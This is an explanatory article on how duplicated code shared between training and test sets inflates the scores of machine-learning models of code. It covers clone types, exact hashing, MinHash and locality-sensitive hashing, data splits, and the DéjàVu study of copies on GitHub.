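# Copied code shared by training and test sets, and how exact and near-duplicate removal change reported results

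## How copied code raises a test score

Machine-learning models of source code learn from existing programs to perform tasks on other programs, such as completing a line as a developer types, suggesting a name for a function, or flagging functions with security flaws. Researchers train and test these models on large collections of files, often from GitHub, a website where programmers publish their projects. These collections contain many copies because programmers reuse their own and each other's code. Pasting working code is quick, and *A Survey on Software Clone Detection Research* (Roy and Cordy, 2007) lists further reasons for copying. For example, a programmer who needs a driver for a new device may start from the driver for a similar one, and a team short of time may put off turning repeated code into one shared routine.

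If copies of the same file appear in both the training and test sets, a model can produce correct answers by memorization, and its test score then overstates how well it performs on new code. This is a form of train-test leakage, in which information about test items reaches a model during training. The usual remedy is deduplication, the removal of repeated items from a dataset.

### Training, testing and memory

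A training set consists of examples with their right answers, and training adjusts the model until its own answers fit them. Its score on those same examples therefore means little. scikit-learn's *Cross-validation*, a page from the manual of a machine-learning library, describes the extreme case of a model that only repeats the answers it has seen, which would score perfectly on those examples and fail on any others. Researchers therefore hold back part of the data as a test set, which the model does not train on. The score on this set, called the held-out score, estimates how well the model generalises, meaning how well it does on material it has not seen. Many researchers also hold back a validation set for choosing between versions of a model. Copies of training examples can leak into the validation set as well as the test set, and the comparison then favours the version that has memorised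 them best.

The estimate is only as good as the newness of the test items. Take this small function in the language C, which adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```c
int total(int n) {
    int sum = 0;
    for (int i = 1; i <= n; i++) {
        sum = sum + i;
    }
    return sum;
}
```

Suppose a model has to name a function that adds up values in a loop, and the correct name is `total`. A model that has learned to recognize such loops may get this right without having seen the function before, but one that trained on the function can get the same score by recalling the name, even if it has learned nothing about loops. *bioLeak* (2026), a paper on leakage in machine learning, points out that even a nearly identical training sample can be enough to make a test sample artificially easy.

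Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, distinguishes three kinds of duplicate by location. In-train duplicates are entirely within the training set, so the model trains on the same code several times and gives it more weight than code that occurs once. In-test duplicates are entirely within the test set, so one right or wrong answer counts once for each copy. Cross-set duplicates are test items with a copy in the training set, and these are the ones that let a model raise its test score by memorizing training code.

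When a dataset contains duplicates, a random split often puts copies of the same file in both the training and test sets. If 30% of the files have exactly one copy each, and a researcher randomly assigns 80% of all files to training, then any test file with a copy has an 80% chance that the copy is in the training set. About 24% of the test set (0.30 × 0.80) therefore has a copy there. Larger groups of copies make this overlap more likely. In a group of three, a test file has no copy in the training set only if both of the others also land in the test set, which happens about 4% of the time.

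### Four types of clone

Software engineers call similar pieces of code clones and sort them into four types by how their text differs. *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* (Svajlenko and Roy, 2020) gives the standard definitions, which apply to anything from a block of a few lines to a whole file.

A Type 1 clone differs from the original only in layout and comments:

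```c
int total(int n)
{   // add up 1 to n
    int sum = 0;
    for (int i = 1; i <= n; i++) { sum = sum + i; }
    return sum;
}
```

A byte-by-byte comparison would miss this copy, but a program that first strips comments and spacing (normalisation) would find the two texts identical.

In a Type 2 clone the identifiers (the names of functions and variables) or the literal values have changed as well, while the structure has stayed the same:

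```c
int addUp(int limit) {
    int result = 0;
    for (int k = 1; k <= limit; k++) {
        result = result + k;
    }
    return result;
}
```

A Type 3 clone has whole statements added, removed or altered. Here a programmer has put in a check for negative input:

```c
int total(int n) {
    int sum = 0;
    if (n < 0) return -1;
    for (int i = 1; i <= n; i++) {
        sum = sum + i;
    }
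    return sum;
}
```

A Type 4 clone does the same work with different text. For every n from zero up, this version returns what the loop returns (leaving aside numbers too large for the computer to store):

```c
int total(int n) {
    return n * (n + 1) / 2;
}
```

Type 4 clones need not involve copying, since two programmers can independently write code that does the same thing. Memorising the loop's text helps a model little with the one-line formula, and a model that recognises the two as equivalent has arguably generalised. Copied code therefore raises test scores mainly through Types 1 to 3. Researchers agree on the boundaries of Types 1 and 2 but, as Svajlenko and Roy note, not on how similar two texts must be to count as Type 3. Any count of near-duplicates, which are copies that overlap heavily without being identical, therefore depends on the chosen threshold.

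A copy in the training set helps a model only if its label also matches the test function's label. The Type 2 version above is little help to a model that predicts function names, because its name has changed to `addUp`. The same renaming doesn't matter to a model that detects security flaws, because it leaves any flaw in place. The Type 3 version could mislead that model, because programmers fix flaws by adding input checks like the one it contains, so the two nearly identical functions may have opposite labels. For this reason, *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) counts two similar functions as duplicates only if their labels agree.

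### The reported score as a weighted average

When a score is the percentage of items a model gets right, the effect of cross-set duplicates is simple arithmetic. Let d be the share of test items that have a copy in the training set. Then

reported score = d × (score on copied items) + (1 − d) × (score on new items).

Allamanis derives a formula of the same form for repeats within a single dataset. As a hypothetical example, suppose two models are tested on a set in which 24% of the items are copies.

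| | Score on copied items | Score on new items | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 50% | 60.8% |
| Model B | 60% | 55% | 56.2% |

Model A's reported score is 0.24 × 95 + 0.76 × 50 = 60.8, and model B's is 0.24 × 60 + 0.76 × 55 = 56.2. A reader of the last column would pick A, although B scores five points higher on new code. The inflation is the reported score minus the score on new items, which equals d times the gap between the two component scores. With the same copies in the test set, it is 10.8 points for A and only 1.2 for B.

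So subtracting a fixed amount from every score won't correct a table of published results. Taking ten points off each would still leave A ahead of B, but their order depends on d, the share of the test set that is copied. The order flips at d = 12.5%, where both models would have a reported score of about 55.6%.

A model may score high on copied items without having memorized them, because the code that people copy most may also be the easiest to predict. For example, a model might do well on standard headers and configuration files even if it had never seen them. Allamanis suggests checking for copies by running a deliberately naive method that looks up the most similar training examples and repeats their answers. If that method scores suspiciously well compared with serious models, the test set probably contains copies of training examples.

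### Precision, recall, F1 and MCC

The percentage of right answers is a bad measure when one answer is rare, and security flaws are rare. Suppose 50 functions out of 1,000 contain a flaw, and a model flags 60, 30 of them correctly. It has 30 true positives, 30 false positives (sound functions that it flagged), 20 false negatives (flaws that it missed) and 920 true negatives. It is right on 950 functions, or 95%, the same as a program that never flags anything.

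Precision is the share of flagged items that are real flaws, here 30 of 60, or 0.50. Recall is the share of real flaws that the model flags, here 30 of 50, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays low if either one is low. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which gives 0.55. The program that never flags anything has a recall and an F1 of zero.

True negatives do not enter into F1. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend a measure that uses all four counts:

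MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

It runs from −1 (every answer wrong) to 1 (every answer right), and random guessing averages 0. The model in the example gets 0.52.

F1 on a whole test set is a weighted average of F1 on the copied part and F1 on the new part, but each part's weight is proportional to its 2TP + FP + FN, not its number of items. Copies of sound functions that the model correctly leaves unflagged therefore have no weight. F1 can be barely inflated in a dataset full of copies, if nearly all of them are easy negatives, or badly inflated in a dataset with few copies. MCC on the whole set is not a weighted average of this kind, and can even lie outside the range of its values on the two parts. For both measures, the dependable method is to remove the copies and recompute the score.

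### Splitting by file, by project or by date

Before removing any duplicates, a researcher can keep many copies from ending up in both the training and test sets by dividing the data differently. *Impact of Evaluation Methodologies on Code Summarization* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways to divide the data for models that write comments or name functions.

The most common way to split a dataset is to shuffle all the items and divide them at random, whichever project they come from. When the items are files, this is a split by file. It can easily put one version of a file in the training set and another in the test set, or separate two files made from the same template. *JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026), a collection of Java functions for testing flaw detectors, includes a random split but labels it an optimistic reference.

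A split by project puts all of a project's files in either the training set or the test set. This prevents copies within a project from appearing in both sets, but not copies shared between projects. Two projects that bundle the same library may be placed in different sets, and so may a project and its fork (a project that began as a copy of another), which may share nearly all their files. Allamanis finds that splitting by project usually helps a good deal but often leaves duplicates across the two sets.

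To split by date, a researcher trains the model on code from before a cut-off and tests it on code from after. This prevents the model from training on code newer than the test code, which the other two splits allow. But the date shows when code entered a file, not when someone first wrote it. If a developer pastes a ten-year-old function into a new file, the function gets a new date. A lightly edited old file can also count as new if the dataset treats each version as a separate item. Nie and colleagues therefore remove duplicates after splitting, whichever split they use.

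Related items can leak without being copies of one another. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026), a paper on how long lines of code survive, gives the example of lines added in one commit, a saved batch of changes. These lines share their context and tend to survive for similar lengths of time, and a split by file can put some in the training set and others in the test set. Deduplication would not catch this, since the lines may have no text in common.

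The right split depends on how people will use the tool. Nie and colleagues imagine a developer who has commented half of a project and wants a model to comment the rest. It is fair to train that model on the commented half, so a random split fits. If the project has no comments yet, a split by project is the fair test. If the model runs in an editor and comments each function as the developer finishes it, the fair test is a split by date.

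### When copies belong in the test

Allamanis would remove duplicates only if the code a tool will handle in use does not contain them. Code completion is a clear case for removal, because developers paste copied blocks instead of retyping them, so a completion tool seldom has to predict one. JsNice, by contrast, predicts readable variable names for JavaScript code whose names have been lost. Its users often submit bundles that include various versions of well-known libraries, so a test without copies would understate how useful it is.

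Even then, the share of copies in the test has to match the share in use, and scraping a dataset from GitHub does not ensure that it will. If 24% of what users submit has a copy in the training data, 60.8% is the correct score for model A, and they should choose it over B. If the share is 5%, A would score 52.25% and B 55.25%, so B is the better choice. A researcher who does not know the share can publish separate scores for copied and new items, so that whoever is choosing the tool can weight them.

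## How exact hashing and MinHash find copies

Finding copies in a large dataset by comparing every file with every other takes too long. A billion files form about 5 × 10^17 pairs, and a computer that checked a million pairs a second would need roughly 16,000 years. Exact hashing avoids these comparisons by giving each file a short number that depends only on its contents, and a program then groups identical files by their numbers. MinHash works similarly for files that overlap but aren't identical.

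### Exact matching with MD5 and SHA-256

MD5 is a hash function, a procedure that turns an input of any length into a number of fixed length, called a digest. An MD5 digest has 128 bits, which programs usually print as 32 hexadecimal digits. Rivest (1992) describes the algorithm in *The MD5 Message-Digest Algorithm*. MD5 pads the input to a multiple of 512 bits and starts from four fixed 32-bit numbers. For each 512-bit block of the input, it then carries out 64 operations that mix the block's contents into the four numbers. The digest is the final values of the four numbers, placed side by side.

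This procedure has no random steps, so equal inputs always have equal digests. Each operation adds in the result of the one before, which spreads a small change in the input over the whole digest. The digest of the text `a` is `0cc175b9c0f1b6a831c399e269772661`, and that of `abc` is `900150983cd24fb0d6963f7d28e17f72`. Adding one space to a source file produces a digest that looks unrelated to the old one.

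To find exact duplicates, a program computes each file's digest once and groups files with equal digests. The digests of a billion files take only 16 gigabytes.

Two different files can in principle have the same digest, since there are more possible files than digests. If digests behave like random 128-bit numbers, a given pair of different files collides with probability 1/2^128. The chance of at least one collision among n files is at most the number of pairs times this probability:

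n(n − 1)/2 × 1/2^128.

For a billion files, this comes to about 1.5 × 10^−21. The chance of an accidental collision becomes substantial only at around 2^64 files, or about 18 billion billion.

Deliberate collisions are much easier to produce. Rivest conjectured that finding two inputs with the same MD5 digest would take about 2^64 operations, but Turner and Chen (2011), in *Updated Security Considerations for the MD5 Message-Digest and the HMAC-MD5 Algorithms*, cite an attack that takes ten seconds or less on a desktop processor. They reject MD5 for digital signatures but still accept it as a guard against accidental errors. Finding copies in ordinary source code is closer to that second use, because programmers have little reason to make two of their functions collide, although some people who write malware might have one.

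SHA-256 avoids this problem. It is specified by NIST, the US standards institute, in a standard for hash functions that make it computationally infeasible to find two messages with the same digest. Its 256-bit digests take twice the storage of MD5's and lower the bound on the probability of an accidental collision among a billion files to about 4 × 10^−60. On files that nobody has tampered with, MD5 and SHA-256 will in practice find the same duplicates. If two studies of the same files report different numbers of exact copies, the difference almost certainly comes from what they hashed, not which function they used.

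### Normalising code before hashing

Different digests show that two files differ, but not by how much. Exact hashing will miss a copy that differs only by a tab in place of a space, or by Windows' two-character line endings, unless the program normalises the files before hashing them.

There is no standard way to find copied files. *SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, 2023), a report on a small code-writing model, lists the rules that developers of other models used to find copies in their training data. CodeGen's developers matched files by SHA-256 hash, AlphaCode's by text with whitespace removed, and InCoder's by the sequence of alphanumeric tokens.

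Normalisation can also merge programs that do different things. In Python, indentation is part of the program:

```python
for x in prices:
    total += x
print(total)
```

```python
for x in prices:
    total += x
    print(total)
```

The upper version prints the sum once, and the lower one prints a running total after every price. Without whitespace, the two are identical. Similarly, `a + b` and `a - b` are identical if only letters and digits are compared.

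A milder option is to replace every run of whitespace with a single space, as *Finding Similar Items*, a chapter of the textbook *Mining of Massive Datasets*, recommends for ordinary text. This keeps neighbouring words apart, but `sum+i` and `sum + i` still count as different. For code, splitting the text into tokens (names, numbers, operators and punctuation marks) and hashing the token sequence usually works better. In Python, changes in indentation have to count as tokens too.

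A program can catch Type 2 clones, where names have changed, by replacing every name with a placeholder before hashing. If all names get the same placeholder, `a - b` and `b - a` become identical. Numbering the names in order of appearance distinguishes the two expressions when a parameter list such as `(a, b)` comes first. None of these methods catches Type 3 clones, because an added statement changes the digest. Finding those copies requires measuring how much two files overlap.

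### From tokens to Jaccard similarity

Broder set out such a measure for web pages in *On the resemblance and containment of documents* (1997). A program turns each document into a sequence of tokens and lists every run of w consecutive tokens, which Broder calls a shingle. The statement `sum = sum + i;` has six tokens and therefore two 5-token shingles, `sum = sum + i` and `= sum + i ;`. A document of n tokens has n − w + 1 shingles.

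The program then compares documents as sets of shingles. The Jaccard similarity of two sets A and B is the number of shingles that occur in both, divided by the number that occur in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The similarity of two sets is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they have nothing in common. Two documents count as near-duplicates if their similarity reaches a chosen threshold. Broder tested the method on over 30 million web pages with a threshold of 0.5 and found 3.6 million groups of matching pages. In 1.5 million of these groups, the pages were not all identical, so exact hashing could not have formed them.

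A set contains each shingle only once, however often it occurs. A long table of zeros in a source file (`0, 0, 0, 0, ...`) has two distinct 5-token shingles, and a table ten times as long has the same two. Broder also describes a version that takes more work to compute but numbers the repeats, so the longer table has more elements.

MinHash results depend heavily on the length of the shingles. The table below compares `total`, the function from the previous section that adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, with edited versions of it. The calculation leaves out comments and counts punctuation marks as tokens.

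| Change to `total` | Similarity, single tokens | Similarity, 5-token shingles |
|---|---|---|
| New layout and comments (Type 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| `sum` renamed to `acc` | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| All four names changed (Type 2) | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Check for negative input added (Type 3) | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| One-line formula instead of the loop (Type 4) | 0.52 | 0.07 |

Renaming one variable shows why the columns differ so much. The function contains 18 distinct tokens, and changing `sum` to `acc` replaces one, so the two versions share 17 of 19 distinct tokens. But `sum` occurs four times, and every shingle that contains it changes. This affects 15 of the function's 34 shingles, so the versions share only 19 of 49. A threshold of 0.85 would catch this copy using single tokens, but even a threshold of 0.7 would miss it using 5-token shingles.

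Single tokens have the opposite weakness because they ignore order. If a programmer moves `return sum;` inside the loop, the function stops after one pass, but its set of tokens stays the same. Short functions in the same language also share most of their keywords and punctuation whether or not anyone copied them, so the one-line formula scores 0.52 on single tokens, close to the renamed copy's 0.64. On Python files, Ben Allal and colleagues found that longer shingles produced fewer false matches but missed more duplicates.

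Some programs cut the text into runs of characters instead of tokens. *Finding Similar Items* advises making shingles long enough that any given one is unlikely to appear in a given document, and suggests five characters for emails and nine for research articles. A "5-gram" can therefore mean five characters in one paper and five tokens in another, and the same threshold has different effects on the same files depending on which is used.

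### What one threshold means at different lengths

Suppose a programmer changes one token in the middle of a function whose 5-token shingles are all distinct. Five shingles contain that token, so the edit replaces five shingles with new ones. If the function has 30 tokens, it has 26 shingles, and the old and new versions share 21 out of 31, a similarity of 0.68. A file of 300 tokens has 296 shingles, and after the same edit the two versions share 291 out of 301, a similarity of 0.97. With a threshold of 0.7, only the two versions of the file count as near-duplicates.

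If a document has m distinct shingles and k tokens change, far enough apart that no shingle contains two of them, the similarity is

(m − 5k) / (m + 5k).

From this follows the number of scattered changes that a copy can contain and still count as a near-duplicate:

| Length in tokens | Similarity after one change | Changes allowed at 0.7 | Changes allowed at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.68 | 0 | 0 |
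| 100 | 0.90 | 3 | 1 |
| 300 | 0.97 | 10 | 4 |
| 3,000 | 0.997 | 105 | 48 |

So the threshold roughly limits the number of changes relative to the code's length. At 0.7, it allows about one scattered change per 28 shingles, so a function needs at least 33 tokens to match a copy with one token changed in the middle. At 0.85, the function needs at least 66 tokens. Deduplicating a collection of short functions at 0.7 can therefore leave many copies that differ by one token, while the same setting on long files removes versions that are dozens of edits apart.

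The similarity score also depends on where the changes fall. Ten scattered changes lower the 300-token file's score to 0.71, but ten changed tokens in a row affect only 14 shingles and lower it to 0.91. A copy with one rewritten passage can therefore score higher than a copy that differs only in a variable's name.

A short piece of code has a low similarity to a long file that contains it. If a programmer pastes `total`, which has 34 shingles, into a file that then has 296, the similarity between the function and the file is 34/296, or 0.11. Broder defines a second measure for such cases, containment, which divides the number of shared shingles by the number in the smaller document and equals 1 in this example. But estimating containment requires a sample that grows with the document, whereas estimating similarity requires only a sample of fixed size. A researcher can instead find copied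 functions by splitting the files into functions and comparing those.

### MinHash signatures

Computing the exact Jaccard similarity of two documents requires going through both sets of shingles. MinHash replaces each set with a short signature, which a program computes once per document. It uses a hash function to assign each shingle in a document a random-looking number and keeps only the lowest. With the same hash function, the probability that two documents have the same lowest number equals their Jaccard similarity.

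To see why, put the shingles of A and B into one pool and find the shingle with the lowest number. If it occurs in both documents, it is the lowest in each, and their minimum values are equal. If it occurs only in A, then it is A's minimum, and B's minimum must be some higher number. (This assumes that no two shingles get the same number.) The minimum values are therefore equal precisely when the lowest shingle in the pool belongs to both documents. Every shingle in the pool is equally likely to be the lowest. The pool contains |A ∪ B| shingles, of which |A ∩ B| belong to both documents, so

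P(min h(A) = min h(B)) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = J(A, B).

The two versions of the 30-token function, which differ by one token, have 31 distinct shingles between them and share 21. Their minimum hash values match with probability 21/31, or 0.68, which is also their similarity.

The proof holds only if every shingle is equally likely to be lowest. In *Min-Wise Independent Permutations*, Broder, Charikar and colleagues call a family of orderings min-wise independent if it has this property for every set. Choosing an ordering completely at random would guarantee the property, but a random ordering of all possible shingles is too large to store. Programs instead use hash functions that come close to having the property.

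A single minimum gives only a yes or a no. A program therefore repeats the procedure with k different hash functions, and the k minimum values form the document's signature. The share of positions at which two signatures agree is an estimate of J. Each position agrees with probability J, so if the hash functions are independent, the number of agreements follows a binomial distribution. The standard error of the estimate is

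√(J(1 − J)/k).

With 256 hashes and a true similarity of 0.7, the standard error of the estimate is √(0.21/256), or about 0.03, so around 95% of estimates fall between 0.64 and 0.76. Halving the error requires four times as many hashes. A signature of 256 four-byte numbers takes up one kilobyte, whether it represents a short function or a file of 10,000 lines.

Broder's original method differs slightly. It uses one random ordering and keeps the s lowest numbers. He judged 100 numbers reasonable for practical purposes and 200 more than enough.

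### Which pairs to compare

Signatures make each comparison faster but don't reduce the number of pairs. According to *Finding Similar Items*, a million documents form half a trillion pairs, which would take almost six days to compare at a microsecond each. Ten million documents would take more than a year, according to Leskovec's (2025) lecture slides on data mining.

Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) avoids most of these comparisons. The program cuts each signature into b bands of r numbers. For each band, it puts documents with the same r numbers into the same bucket. Two documents that share a bucket in at least one band become a candidate pair, and the program ignores all other pairs.

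Suppose two documents have similarity s. At any one position their signatures agree with probability s. All r positions in a band agree with probability s^r, so the band fails to match with probability 1 − s^r. All b bands fail with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The probability that the documents become a candidate pair is therefore

1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

This probability follows an S-shaped curve as s increases, low for dissimilar pairs and close to 1 for very similar ones. The numbers b and r determine where the curve rises. A signature of 256 hashes can be split into 17 bands of 15, with one hash left over. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (Alrashed and Orabona, 2025), a study of overlapping web-text collections, uses 112 hashes in 14 bands of 8.

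| Similarity | 17 bands of 15 | 14 bands of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05% | 5.3% |
| 0.7 | 7.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.85 | 78.9% | 98.8% |
| 0.9 | 98.0% | 99.96% |

For example, a pair with similarity 0.85 matches on all 15 hashes in a band with probability 0.85^15, or 0.087, so a single band misses the pair with probability 0.913. All 17 bands miss it with probability 0.913^17, or 0.211, which leaves a 78.9% chance of finding it.

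The two arrangements differ little at a similarity of 0.9. At 0.7, the bands of 15 hashes find one pair in thirteen, while the bands of 8 find more than half with fewer than half as many hashes in total. The chance of becoming a candidate passes 50% at a similarity of 0.81 with the bands of 15 and 0.68 with the bands of 8. *Finding Similar Items* approximates this point as (1/b)^(1/r) for b bands of r hashes, which gives 0.83 and 0.72.

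Readers therefore cannot tell from a stated threshold alone which copies a study could find. If a researcher sets the threshold at 0.7 but uses 17 bands of 15 hashes, the program will not examine most of the pairs just above it. In the blog post *Finding near-duplicates with Jaccard similarity and MinHash*, the programmer who writes Made of Bugs suspects that OpenAI used a more extreme setting when preparing the training data for its language model GPT-3, treating documents as duplicates only if all ten of their hashes matched. That would amount to one band of ten, and a pair would need a similarity of 0.93 to have an even chance of detection.

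These probabilities apply to one pair at a time. If a file has many copies, the program is likely to find some of the pairs, and it may find a copy in one comparison that it missed in another. If a test file has only one copy in the training set, the program has only one chance to find it.

### Checking the candidates

Two documents can share a bucket without being similar. With 14 bands of 8 hash values, about one in nineteen pairs at similarity 0.5 becomes a candidate. A large collection usually has far more dissimilar pairs than similar ones, so even a low rate of false candidates can produce many of them.

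Pipelines differ in how they handle the candidates. Khan, Underwood and colleagues (2025), in *LSHBloom*, treat every candidate as a duplicate. They estimate that an ordinary LSH index for five billion documents would take up 277 terabytes, so they save space by replacing it with Bloom filters. These compact arrays of bits record whether a band's value has probably occurred before, but not in which document. As a result, the pipeline can't compare the documents in a pair or tell whether the earlier copy was in the training set.

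Alrashed and Orabona compare the full signatures of each candidate pair and accept it if the estimated similarity exceeds 0.8. With 112 hashes, the standard error at that threshold is about 0.04, so some pairs are wrongly accepted or rejected. A program can remove this error by computing the true Jaccard similarity from the shingles. Ben Allal and colleagues describe a pipeline for code files that does this. The amount of computation is manageable because candidates are a tiny fraction of all pairs.

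An exact calculation still can't make up for a poor choice of shingles. If the shingles are single tokens, it will confirm that two functions use the same tokens, even if only one of them returns in the middle of its loop. Checking also can't recover pairs that never shared a bucket. To miss fewer pairs, *Finding Similar Items* recommends choosing b and r so that the curve rises below the intended threshold. This is sensible for measuring leakage because a missed copy stays in the test set and keeps inflating the score, whereas a false candidate only takes time to reject.

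### Chains of matches

Exact duplicates fall into separate groups because if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. This doesn't hold for near-duplicates. Suppose A, B and C are successive versions of a 300-token file, and each update changes eight scattered tokens, never in the same part twice. A and B share 256 of 336 shingles, a similarity of 0.76, and so do B and C. A and C differ by sixteen changes, so they share only 216 of 376 shingles, a similarity of 0.57. With a threshold of 0.7, A matches B and B matches C, but A does not match C.

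Similarity can fall only so fast along such a chain. Broder notes that the distance 1 − J obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. If each link has a similarity of at least 0.7, documents two links apart have a similarity of at least 0.4, and documents three links apart have a similarity of at least 0.1. With four or more links there is no guaranteed minimum, so the documents at the ends of the chain may have no shingles in common.

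One way to form groups is to put all files that are linked, directly or through other files, into one group. Alrashed and Orabona do this, and *UltraData-Code* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does it for billions of code files. All three versions of the example file then belong to one group, and keeping one means deleting the other two. This can delete files that have little in common with the one that stays.

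Broder suggests a quicker method, in which each group has a representative and a new document joins a group only if it resembles the representative closely enough. The result can then depend on the order in which the files are read, so two researchers with the same files and the same threshold can end up with datasets of different sizes. Suppose B is close enough to both A and C, but A and C are too far from each other. If the program reads A first, B joins A's group and C starts its own, and keeping one file per group leaves two files. If it reads B first, A and C both join B's group, which leaves only B.

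### Choosing which copy to keep

After grouping, a keep rule determines which members of each group stay in the dataset. Alrashed and Orabona keep the document their program processed first, so the result is reproducible as long as the order stays the same. Tu and colleagues rank the files in each group by their repositories' GitHub stars (a sign of popularity), then by repository age and file length, and keep about half of them. Keeping half may suit a training corpus, but a random split of the remaining files could still put near-duplicates in both the training and test sets.

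When copies are identical byte for byte, the keep rule doesn't affect the remaining text. It can still change the project, date or label attached to that text, and therefore which side of a split by project or date the copy falls on. For near-duplicates, the rule also changes the code itself. If one version of a function has a security flaw and another has the fix, the rule determines which version stays in the dataset. Across a whole dataset, this can shift the proportion of flawed functions.

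A researcher who has already split the data also has to choose which set to delete copies from. Deleting them from the test set leaves the training set unchanged, so the same trained model can be scored again on the smaller test set. Deleting them from the training set keeps the test set comparable with earlier results, but the researcher must retrain the model on less data. A researcher who hasn't yet split the data can instead keep every copy and assign each group of duplicates entirely to training or testing. This keeps the duplicates the program has found from appearing in both sets, but leaves duplicates within the test set.

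## GitHub in 2017: counting copies by three matching rules

*DéjàVu* (Lopes, Maj and colleagues, 2017) counted the copied files in 4.5 million GitHub projects in Java, C or C++, Python and JavaScript. Even with forks excluded, only about 85 million of the 428 million files were distinct. The study was meant to help researchers who sample projects from GitHub, since a sample with many copies can bias their results.

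Summaries of the study give different figures for the share of copies. The paper's abstract gives 70%. The paper's table of file counts, reprinted with the rest of the text in Máj's *Analyzing Large Code Repositories* (2023), lists 84.9 million distinct files out of 427.8 million, so 80% of the files are surplus copies. An earlier abstract by Lopes and colleagues on the conference website gives 79%, but for a smaller collection of 258 million files. In all these counts, ten identical files are one distinct file and nine surplus copies.

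### Three matching rules

The strictest rule compares the MD5 digests of whole files, so it finds only copies that are identical byte for byte.

Under the second rule, a program drops comments, spacing, punctuation and operators, counts how often each remaining token occurs, and computes the MD5 digest of that list. For the function `total` from the earlier sections, the list contains 19 tokens: `int`, `sum` and `i` four times each, `n` twice, and `total`, `for`, `return`, `0` and `1` once each. A copy with new layout and comments has the same token hash, but a version that subtracts instead of adding and one that returns in the middle of the loop also have it. Lopes and colleagues considered such accidental matches unlikely and saw no reordered files in the pairs they sampled at random. They found unrelated binary files, disguised as Java files, that shared a token hash because the program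 could extract very few tokens from them.

The third rule finds near-duplicates with SourcererCC, a clone detector that Sajnani, Saini and colleagues (2015), in *SourcererCC*, designed for very large collections. It compares the same kind of list, called a bag of tokens, in which repeated tokens count each time. Two bags A and B match at a threshold θ if

|A ∩ B| ≥ θ × max(|A|, |B|).

Lopes and colleagues set θ to 0.8. The check for negative input adds five tokens to `total` (`if`, `n`, `0`, `return` and `1`), so the longer version has 24. The two versions share 19 tokens and would need to share 20 to match. Renaming `sum` to `acc` leaves 15 shared tokens out of 19, and a match requires 16. Both copies miss by one token, but a longer file can have more edits and still match.

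This 80% threshold is looser than a Jaccard threshold of 0.8. If two bags of 100 tokens share 80, their union has 120, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.67. SourcererCC also ignores token order, so a study that uses 5-token shingles and a Jaccard threshold of 0.8 is much stricter than this one, even though "80% similar" could describe the duplicates in both.

### How SourcererCC avoids comparing every pair

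In the slides *The Curious Case of Code Duplication in GitHub*, Lopes assumes that each comparison takes ten milliseconds. At that speed, comparing all pairs of the 13.6 million JavaScript files with distinct token hashes would take about 29,000 years.

SourcererCC sorts the tokens in every file by how common they are in the whole collection, with the rarest first. Sajnani and colleagues give an example with two blocks of five tokens, {a, b, c, d, e} and {b, c, d, e, f}. At a threshold of 0.8, the blocks must share at least four tokens, so each can have at most one token that the other lacks. The first token they share must then be among the first two in both blocks, as b is here. If the blocks shared none of their first two tokens, the program could rule out a match without reading the rest.

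If two blocks have t tokens each and must share at least i, the program only needs to check the first t − i + 1. For files of 300 tokens that must share 240, that is 61. The program indexes only these tokens and uses the index to look up candidates. Sorting tokens by rarity keeps the number of candidates low, because rare tokens tend to be names from a particular project. Nearly every file contains tokens such as `int` or `i`, so indexing those would return far too many candidates.

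A second filter uses the position of a match. Suppose the first block is only {a, b, c, d}. The larger block still has five tokens, so a match requires four shared tokens. Both blocks have b among their first two tokens, but only two tokens follow b in the shorter block. The blocks can therefore share at most three tokens, and the program rejects the pair. Neither filter discards a pair that meets the threshold, whereas locality-sensitive hashing misses some matches by chance.

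A pair that meets the threshold may not be a real clone. Sajnani and colleagues had three judges inspect 390 pairs reported by SourcererCC, and the judges accepted 355, or 91%. The false matches included unrelated code that used the same library in a similar way. On a benchmark of real Java clones, SourcererCC found 98% of Type 2 clones and 93% of Type 3 clones that were at least 90% similar, but only 61% of Type 3 clones that were 70% to 90% similar. These results are for functions at a threshold of 0.7, so they are only a rough guide to its accuracy on whole files at 0.8.

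### What each rule found

The table shows what each rule added to the one before, as a share of all files in the language.

| | Java | C/C++ | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files (millions) | 72.9 | 61.6 | 31.6 | 261.7 |
| Surplus copies by file hash | 40% | 73% | 71% | 94% |
| Further surplus copies by token hash | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| Remaining files with a SourcererCC match | 26% | 10% | 9% | 2% |
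| Remaining files without a match | 30% | 13% | 19% | 3% |

Ignoring layout and comments turned up few additional copies, so most copied files on GitHub were identical. SourcererCC's share is small in three of the languages because hashing had already removed most of the files. Among the files that remained, 46% in Java, 43% in C and C++, 39% in JavaScript and 32% in Python had a near match. Removing only exact copies would therefore leave many near-duplicates.

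Excluding very small files barely reduced the rate of duplication. The most common file was the empty file, with close to 2.2 million copies in Python alone. But when Lopes and colleagues left out files with fewer than 50 tokens, the share of distinct files stayed at 60% in Java and 27% in C and C++, and rose only from 29% to 31% in Python and from 6% to 7% in JavaScript.

### Copied libraries

JavaScript's figure is so extreme mainly because of one folder. Many JavaScript projects use npm, a program that downloads the libraries a project needs, and any libraries those need, into a folder called `node_modules`. Projects that included the folder had a median of 63 different packages in it and a maximum of 1,261. GitHub recommends leaving the folder out of published projects, since npm can download its contents again. Only 6% of the JavaScript projects included it, but their library files made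 up almost 70% of all JavaScript files. Some of their owners may have been following npm's official advice, which before 2015 was to publish the libraries along with the project, according to a blog post about the paper, also titled *DéjàVu*.

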